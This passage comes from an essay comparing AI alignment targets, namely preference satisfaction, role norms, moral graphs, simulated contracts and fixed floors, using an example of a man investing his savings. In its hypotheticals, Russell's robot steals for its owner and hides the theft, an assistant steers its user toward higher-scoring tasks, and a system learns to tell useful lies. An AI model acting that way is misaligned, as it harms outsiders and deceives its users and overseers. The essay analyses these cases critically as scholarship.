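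In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued for counting only personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for himself, and excluding external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Ten people want to swim and twelve want to see plays. Five others would use neither, but they admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. The pool wins by 15 to 12. Dworkin objected that this counts some swimmers twice, once for their own preference and once for an admirer's. On his view, even kind external preferences can give some people more say than others.

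Dworkin was writing about how governments should justify their decisions, and his rule would be too strict for a personal assistant. Many of a parent's strongest preferences are about her children, and an assistant that ignored those preferences would serve her badly.

Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), compared two ways of dealing with objectionable preferences. A society can count every preference and then use rights to block unacceptable results, or it can remove some preferences before counting the rest. Goodin defended the second approach, partly because people may not want all of their own preferences acted on. If the assistant only protected Ana's rights, Ben's malice could still determine anything that violated none of them, such as who gets the bed by the window.

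Russell takes up the problem in *Human Compatible* by writing a person's utility as his own well-being plus some multiple of other people's. In a simplified version, if *w* stands for well-being,

*u*(Ben) = *w*(Ben) + *c* × *w*(Ana).

Ben is kind if *c* is positive, indifferent if it is zero and sadistic if it is negative. Russell sides with Harsanyi and would let designers have machines disregard sadism. Envy is harder to separate out. Suppose Ben also cares how far ahead of Ana he is, and let *e* measure how much. Then

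*u*(Ben) = *w*(Ben) + *c* × *w*(Ana) + *e* × [*w*(Ben) − *w*(Ana)]
= (1 + *e*) × *w*(Ben) + (*c* − *e*) × *w*(Ana).

If *e* is larger than *c*, Ben gains whenever Ana loses, as a sadist would. Russell points out that envy and pride work the same way in this formula. But someone who wants a nicer car than his neighbour's isn't a sadist, and a machine that ignored every such preference would ignore much ordinary ambition. The machine would also need to know people's motives, because Ben would ask for the light off in the same words whether he was a light sleeper or wanted to annoy Ana.

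Excluding malicious preferences seems to appeal to something other than preference. Ben's preference is as real as Ana's, and it might be stronger and well informed. Someone who thinks that only preferences matter could exclude none and trust that victims' preferences will usually outweigh their tormentors'. This works for the lamp, but it fails if enough people share the malicious preference. If a man's preference not to be humiliated has a strength of 100, and each of a million viewers has a preference of strength 0.001 for watching it happen, the total favours humiliating him by 1,000 to 100.

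She could also argue that people would prefer a machine to ignore malice, including their own. Most people probably would. But the victim's protection would then depend on what everyone else happens to prefer, and it would disappear in a society that was content to see a minority suffer.

Harsanyi's own answer is better. If we satisfy preferences because we care about the people who have them, then caring about both Ana and Ben gives us no reason to help one hurt the other. This is convincing, but it implies that preferences matter because of our concern for people. That concern determines which preferences the machine should add up, and is not itself one of them.

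### Whose preferences count

Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. On the dispositional account, animals have preferences too, but they can't rate a chatbot's answers. If only human preferences count, a machine has reason to protect hens only as much as people care about them. Nobody can ask future people anything yet, so their interests also affect what the machine does only if people alive now care about them.

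Excluding all external preferences, as Dworkin wanted to, creates a problem because people's concern for animals and future generations is an external preference. If a designer excluded all such preferences and counted only people alive today, animals and future people would not be considered at all.

The designer could instead count the preferences of animals and future people directly. Counting animals would require comparing the strength of preferences across species, which is much harder than comparing Ana's with Ben's. With future people, the machine's decisions might affect how many there are and who they are, so it would need to know whether creating someone with satisfied preferences counts as an improvement. If it does, the machine could raise the total by creating more and more people, and we can't tell from the preferences of people alive today whether it should.

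In practice, companies that use feedback count the preferences of a much smaller group, because only the people who give ratings directly influence the reward model. When an assistant takes Ana's side in a quarrel with her sister, Ana can give the response a thumbs-up, but her sister, who may never have used the assistant, can't rate it.

### A loyal machine for each person

In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects the idea that each machine could serve only its owner, which would avoid the need to combine people's preferences. He imagines a robot called Robbie whose owner, Harriet, doesn't care about anyone else. Robbie might steal from other people's bank accounts for her, and if the law made Harriet liable, he would make sure that nobody could detect the theft. Even if we could prevent outright crimes, he would still jump queues and find legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense,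 which would become intolerable on a large scale. But Russell also thinks nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about everyone, so he concludes that Robbie needs some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for him.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) objects that any extra loyalty brings the problem back. Suppose Robbie gives Harriet's gains twice the weight of a stranger's. If he takes $100 from a stranger and gives it to her, he counts a gain of 200 and a loss of 100, so he has a reason to steal. A reader replied that a machine could treat harming people differently from failing to help them. That seems right, but Robbie would then need a rule about what counts as harm as well as the weights.

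Hanson also thinks Russell is wrong to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Loyal robots would then cause no more trouble of this kind than clever human servants do. Hanson doesn't go as far as arguing that loyal robots would be better than robots that served everyone. He relies more on robots monitoring each other than on the law, though a legal system could strengthen his case.

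An advantage of his proposal is that nobody has to compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Ana's assistant could negotiate with Ben's, and they might agree on half past ten, or on a small reading lamp. But the result of a negotiation depends on what each side has to offer. Someone with more money or a better assistant would tend to get more, and animals, future people and anyone without an assistant would have nobody negotiating for them.

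Robots that monitor each other also need a definition of cheating. Jumping a queue is an offence only because people have a rule about queues. Ana and Ben would need rules they could both accept, such as that neither may unplug the other's lamp, before their assistants could serve them loyally without starting a fight.

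## Rival targets: norms, reasons and agreed principles

If Ana and Ben need shared rules before their assistants can serve them, perhaps AI systems should aim to follow such rules and treat preferences as one kind of information among others. Several groups of researchers have proposed targets of this kind.

An example helps to compare these targets. Leo, who is 61, asks his AI assistant to put £60,000 into a friend's new restaurant. The money is most of what he and his wife have saved, and it is in a joint account, so either of them may legally move it. An assistant that satisfied Leo's preferences would need to know whether he really wants to invest and perhaps whether he would still want to if he knew how often new restaurants fail.

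### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broadest case for changing the target. They use "preferentism" for a family of views that treat preferences as basic, and they divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as they can, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
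3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. An AI system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Someone could accept one thesis and reject another, but most alignment methods assume at least two. RLHF assumes the first when it fits scores to people's choices, and the fourth when it pools the choices of many raters.

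Many of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections are familiar by now, such as systematic mistakes, gaps in people's rankings and preferences that change. They add a common diagnosis, which is that people prefer things for reasons, so a theory that starts from preferences leaves out something more basic. For example, Leo can use expected utility theory to work out how to pursue his ends, but not whether they are worth pursuing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss many topics briefly and don't claim to refute any of the four theses decisively. Their diagnosis is more persuasive than some of their individual arguments.

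### Reasons behind a ranking

Philosophers call "preference" a thin concept because saying that someone prefers one option to another gives their ranking but not the reasons for it. Thick concepts, such as honesty, health and beauty, both describe and evaluate. When we call someone honest, we describe how she speaks and also approve of it.

An assistant needs thick concepts, such as loyalty, to predict what someone will want when circumstances change. Suppose Leo would rather invest in his friend's restaurant than in an index fund. He may want to stand by his friend or he may expect a high return, and either motive produces the same ranking. If the friend then sells the business to a stranger, Leo will lose interest if his motive was loyalty, but may not if it was the return. An assistant could predict his response if it knew his reason, but not from the ranking alone.

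An engineer might try to capture the reasons by scoring each option for qualities such as loyalty and security, then adding the scores with suitable weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a good start but see two problems. First, a weighted sum always ranks the options, even when Leo can't. Second, thick concepts are hard to score because a machine can't observe them directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, it has to work out what someone was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

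They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Leo's might go as follows:

1. **Evaluate.** He judges the options separately by each value that matters to him. Loyalty favours investing all £60,000, and security favours investing nothing.
2. **Commensurate.** He weighs the values against each other for this particular choice. He might decide that he and his wife need £40,000 in safe savings, and that beyond this he wants to do as much as he can for his friend.
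3. **Decide.** He acts on the resulting ranking, which puts an investment of £20,000 first.

Leo may also get stuck at the second stage. If he can't say how much security the friendship is worth, the model leaves the options unranked. The model is meant to describe how people decide rather than how a machine should. It doesn't require Leo to go through all three stages every time, since people often act from habit.

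This is a plausible account of a considered choice, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer it as a research direction and don't test it. Most of the difficulty is in the second stage. At noon, Ana presumably weighs sleep against time to herself, and after midnight she weighs them again and reaches the opposite result. The model helps an assistant understand both results but not choose between them.

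### Where preferences are good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scoring by preference is adequate for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a journey can usually say how much they would pay for better quality, or how much time they would give up for comfort, so a single score leaves out little. A slightly wrong score also does limited damage if the system does one job and then stops.

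If one assistant handles many kinds of task, engineers could give it a separate scoring rule for each kind and have it maximise its total score over time. But if it usually scores 10 for sorting Leo's photographs and 4 for helping with his taxes, it could raise its total by persuading him to ask for help with photographs instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank different ways of doing the tasks it gets, but not rank one series of tasks against another. It would then have no reason to steer Leo towards photographs. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

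They also think that people misdescribe RLHF. Raters often say which reply is more helpful or follows the instructions better. These are judgements about what makes a good reply, and a rater may enjoy a reply that she judges to be bad. On this view, RLHF already teaches standards of conduct, and the preferences are just the data the system learns them from. That seems right about raters who work from written guidelines. It is less convincing about the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used before GPT-4o became so flattering, which may mean only that users liked the reply.

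### What a good assistant would do

Role norms are standards of conduct for a social role, such as doctor or teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant. It still needs to learn what its user prefers, but the norms determine how it uses that information.

Their sketch of a good assistant has four parts. The assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. It helps someone facing a hard choice understand the options, without pretending to know which is best. It puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse if she asked it to do the harm.

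Such an assistant would explain the risk to Leo, ask what he is counting on the savings for, and probably mention his wife. It would leave him to decide whether the friendship is worth £60,000.

This improves on the third thesis because it still guides the assistant when there is no fact about what Leo prefers. But some of the old problems return. An assistant that gives Ana's values priority over her request for another video has to know whether she values sleep or an hour to herself more deeply, and Ana herself may not know.

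Assistants also affect people who don't use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. They imagine a company asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to measure users' enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether the chatbot should write such stories, since it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto.

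Negotiated norms have practical advantages. People who could never agree on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences may still agree that self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. Norms also don't require anyone to build or trust a single machine that plans for all of humanity.

People might fail to agree even on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine can often follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that when a system hardly affects outsiders, people can run separate systems under different rules. Their proposal offers least when a system could seriously harm outsiders, which is when agreement matters most. For those cases, they give only a reason to hope that people will settle on minimal safety standards.

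### Asking people for values and reasons

Somebody has to turn what people think into principles a machine can use. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose a method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They start with a hard question for a chatbot, such as how it should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method has two steps:

1. A language model interviews each participant about what a good response would pay attention to. A values card records the result.
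2. Participants compare two cards for the same situation and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser.

Together, these judgements form a "moral graph", in which each arrow points from one value to another that people consider wiser. An algorithm then uses the arrows to find the values that people consider wisest overall, and developers could train a chatbot on those.

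The interviews are meant to uncover the values behind people's slogans. Some participants began with responses like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they cared about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors, or about how her choice fitted her own faith. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by the method's inventors and their co-authors, reports that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

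This is encouraging, because people who lose a vote often resent the result. But a process can seem fair without producing wiser values. The interviewer may also shape the answers, as questions about bets and prices do. Someone who believes that the Bible's command settles the matter might find that the interview has turned it into one consideration among several, which is a substantial change to her view.

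In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) start from the comparisons that companies already collect and add people's explanations. In one comparison, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask for clarification, and the rater prefers the longer one. The rater explained that the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a machine might infer that people like detail, because the choice fits either principle.

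Bell and colleagues' method has a language model rewrite each explanation as a general principle, groups similar principles, and summarises each group. It then keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. Explanations alone miss a lot, because people don't complain about behaviour a chatbot already avoids. Safety came up in 2.5% of the raters' records, but in 10.7% of the general statements about AI in the PRISM survey. Bell and colleagues therefore took five principles from explanations and five from PRISM.

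They compared this list of ten with a list that an earlier method had learned from choices without explanations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 51 people chose between the two lists for their own use | 41 preferred the new list |
| The same people chose a list to govern AI for the US population | 40 preferred the new list |
| 50 other people rated principles one at a time | Almost no difference, though they considered the old list's principles slightly fairer |
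| Researchers labelled replies to 100 hostile prompts from a small model trained on each list | Harmful or violent suggestions in 11% with the new list and 37% with the old |

Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a set of principles as a whole. This makes sense, because someone who sees a whole list can notice what is missing. But the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped. Half of the new list came from a different survey, and the comments suggest that people preferred the new list because of this half. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who chose the new list. To test whether explanations help, researchers would need to compare two lists learned from the same choices, one with the explanations and one without.

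Bell and colleagues also stress that their method produces only candidate principles. The participants whose words went into them never saw the finished list, so people would still have to discuss and ratify it.

### Simulating an agreement

Negotiation is slow, and an assistant can't gather everyone affected each time it acts. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach. Contractualism is the view that principles get their authority from what people would agree to under fair conditions. An AI system could consult the people involved, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply an existing rule. Consulting people takes the most effort and applying a rule the least, so the system should choose based on how unusual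 the case is and how much is at stake.

They give the example of a town that bans noise after ten in the evening. The ban stands in for asking the neighbours each time, which would take more effort. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a machine that understood the ban's purpose could make an exception.

To define the ideal agreement, Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash bargaining solution. This multiplies together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement,

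Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ,

and picks the arrangement with the largest product. Suppose one plan for the bedroom lamp gains Ana 1 and Ben 11, while another gains each of them 5. Adding favours the first plan by 12 to 10, but multiplying favours the second by 25 to 11.

The product also avoids a problem with adding utilities. If we measure Ana's gains in units a hundred times smaller, the totals become 111 and 505, and the other plan now has the higher total. The products become 1,100 and 2,500, so their order stays the same. We therefore don't have to compare a unit of Ana's utility with a unit of Ben's.

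Unfortunately, the comparison is needed again when the machine decides how hard to think. In their formula, the machine chooses a method by taking the expected product and subtracting the effort the method requires. With Ana's smaller units, the product is a hundred times larger but the effort is the same, so the machine would work harder on the same lamp just because of the units. Someone would have to set an exchange rate between people's gains and the machine's effort, and the mathematics of bargaining doesn't provide one.

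Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. The ordinary rule gave the right answer in the easy half, but in the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases and poorly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote much longer answers. Models that chose a method first fell in between.

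These results show that models can follow the instructions, but not that simulated bargaining gives good answers. The researchers wrote the cases and the correct answers themselves, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the ideal bargain. An assistant that opens protected files whenever it predicts that the owner would consent is only as safe as its predictions, and the owner can't object until afterwards.

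### Institutions and written principles

Even a perfect method for learning Leo's values would help him little if the company behind his assistant earned a commission on restaurant investments. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions and AI systems at the same time. They describe how information about people is lost as it passes from users to companies to investors. For example, someone wants closer friendships, but a feed algorithm records this as engagement, the company counts her among its daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. This can happen even when everyone involved is doing their job well by the measure they have.

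Their remedy is "thick models of value", which put some structure on what can count as a value. They compare this structure to grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. Such a model might require that a value be more than a means to something else. Leo's hope for a high return would then not count as a value, but the secure retirement he wants to pay for might. The model might also count a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. It could then represent why the rejection of slavery was progress, whereas a preference ranking records only a change.

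Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that negotiate for thousands of customers at once and pay an AI company according to how well those customers' lives go by their own values. This would remove the incentive behind the commission, but it needs a measure of flourishing that companies can't manipulate, and nobody has one. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

They contrast these models with what they call "values-as-text", in which they include Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both rely on principles in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against the written constitution and revises it, and engineers train the model on the revisions. An AI system then compares further replies by the same principles, and engineers use those comparisons to train a reward model. The target is now a text, but the reward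 model still gives each reply a single score, much as in RLHF.

Edelman and colleagues object that plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose an AI is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might provide the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" fits all three. If developers later add "but be safe", they can't predict how the two instructions will interact.

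This is a good objection to a list of slogans, but a weaker one to a long document that gives reasons, ranks its principles and works through examples, because these add structure. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism on similar grounds, since legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpretation. Written principles may therefore benefit more from an institution that interprets them, as courts interpret law, than from a new format.

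### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that the main problem with preferences is instead that people often want bad things, even when their preferences are coherent and widely shared. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. By another estimate, about 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. If people with such views negotiated norms for AI, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, the result might endorse bribery or beating children.

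Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to meet minimum standards that no one's preferences can lower. They think a system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. It may never break one of these three constraints to get a better result, but it can always refuse a request. Once it meets the minimum standards, it should adapt to people's differences, such as how much they expect to rely on their families in old age.

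They make honesty a constraint because a system that engineers judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it or, in Leo's case, exaggerate the risk to protect his retirement. Under this constraint, the system can choose what to emphasise but can't say anything it takes to be false. This seems a better safeguard against well-meaning manipulation than any of the proposals for idealising preferences.

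The floor is less useful for deciding what to aim at. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how competence is measured, and that choosing a contested goal is a legitimate matter of values. Leo's assistant therefore can't use the floor to decide whether a good outcome is a high return, a safe retirement or a friend who gets his chance, and has to go back to Leo to find out.

It also doesn't clearly exclude some of the views that most worry Kazeev and Phan, such as support for marital segregation by caste and for laws against same-sex relationships. An assistant could help a family find a bride of the right caste without saying anything false or breaking a law. Governments can also apply a cruel law predictably, and predictability is what Kazeev and Phan mean by the rule of law. Ruling these out requires a further principle about what people owe one another.

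### What happens to Leo's £60,000

The table shows how each target would apply to Leo's request. Some entries are guesses because several proposals depend on principles that people haven't yet agreed on or supplied.

| Target | What the assistant considers | What it probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's actual preferences | Whether he wants to invest | Confirms the request and moves the money |
| Leo's informed preferences | What he would want if he understood the risk | Explains the risk, then does as he asks |
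| Role norms | How a good assistant treats a hard choice | Explains the risk, asks about his retirement, urges him to talk to his wife, and leaves the choice to him |
| Values from a moral graph | What people think wise advice attends to | Builds the conversation around those values, such as whether he could live with the loss |
| Principles from stated reasons | Rules drawn from what raters said | Answers accurately and without condescension, but may have no rule about joint savings |
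| Simulated agreement | What Leo and his wife would both accept | Holds the transfer until it has asked her, unless it is confident that she would agree |
| Thick values and better institutions | His reasons, and who profits from the advice | Asks what the money is for, and works for a company that earns nothing from the transfer |
| Fixed floor | Accuracy, honesty, lawfulness and his own goal | Gives an honest estimate of the risk, then moves the money, because this is legal |

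Most of these assistants would tell Leo the truth about restaurants. They differ more in how they treat his wife. An assistant that follows only Leo's preferences considers her only as much as he does. The fixed floor doesn't protect her either, since the law lets him use the account. Simulated agreement gives her a say before the money moves, which seems right, but it delays something Leo is legally free to do.

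They also differ on what the assistant would do if Leo hears everything and still insists. It would probably go ahead under role norms, but it might not under simulated agreement, because his insistence isn't evidence that his wife agrees.

### How a preferentist can reply

People who think AI should satisfy preferences have good replies to these proposals, one of which is that agreement depends on preference. Leo's wife accepts an arrangement if she prefers it to having none, and Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit in terms of preferences or welfare. A moral graph likewise consists of judgements that one value is better than another, which look very much like preferences on Hausman's account. Even Bell and colleagues keep the principles that best predict what raters chose.

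This reply shows that the rival targets depend on preferences, but not that satisfying preferences is the goal. A court needs to hear what both sides want, but its task isn't to maximise their combined satisfaction. In a fair negotiation, Leo may not lie to his wife or threaten her, even if he would prefer to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can therefore accept that preferences are the main input to an agreement while denying that satisfying them is its purpose.

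The preferentist can also ask why anyone should follow a role norm. A gangster's debt collector also has a role with standards for doing it well. We want assistants to be honest and doctors to keep secrets because people are better off when they do, and if a norm helped nobody, we would want to drop it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that good norms are the ones people could fairly agree on. But people decide which norms to agree to largely by considering how a norm would affect them and those they care about.

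This reply is also partly right. Role norms do need a justification from outside the role, and much of it comes from people's interests. But interests aren't the same as preferences. The women in Andhra Pradesh had an interest in clean water before they had any preference for it that an assistant could have satisfied. So the argument shows that role norms aren't the final authority, but it doesn't show that preferences are.

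Preferentists can object to a fixed floor on the grounds that somebody has to choose it. Kazeev and Phan answer that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whatever a population wants. This distinguishes accuracy from, say, views about gender roles, but it doesn't explain why these benchmarks should bind people who would rather have something else. Kazeev and Phan admit that choosing the benchmarks is itself part of a tradition. The objection is correct, but it applies to preferentists too, because somebody has to choose whose preferences count, how to weigh them and whether to exclude malicious ones. Calling the result "what people prefer" makes those choices harder to see, while a published floor at least lets people object to it.

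The most ambitious reply is that a rich enough preference can include everything the critics want. If Leo cares about loyalty, he prefers futures in which he is loyal. If he thinks an assistant should be honest even when it hurts, he prefers an honest one. A reward that scores each moment separately can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, but a utility function over whole histories can, by giving a higher value to those in which he keeps it. Preferences could even include reasons for acting, so that Leo prefers helping his friend out of affection to helping him for profit.

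This is mostly right as a claim about representation. Such a function can express nearly anything except gaps in a ranking, which a set of functions can handle. But allowing richer preferences worsens the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because even more of them fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits what she did, but it predicts nothing about her next visit.

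To rule out such a function, the assistant needs some idea of what people usually care about and why. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that correcting preferences for ignorance or bias takes judgements that the ranking doesn't contain. The preferentist can write these judgements into Leo's utility function afterwards, but the assistant would first have to find them by asking Leo why he wants to give his friend the money.
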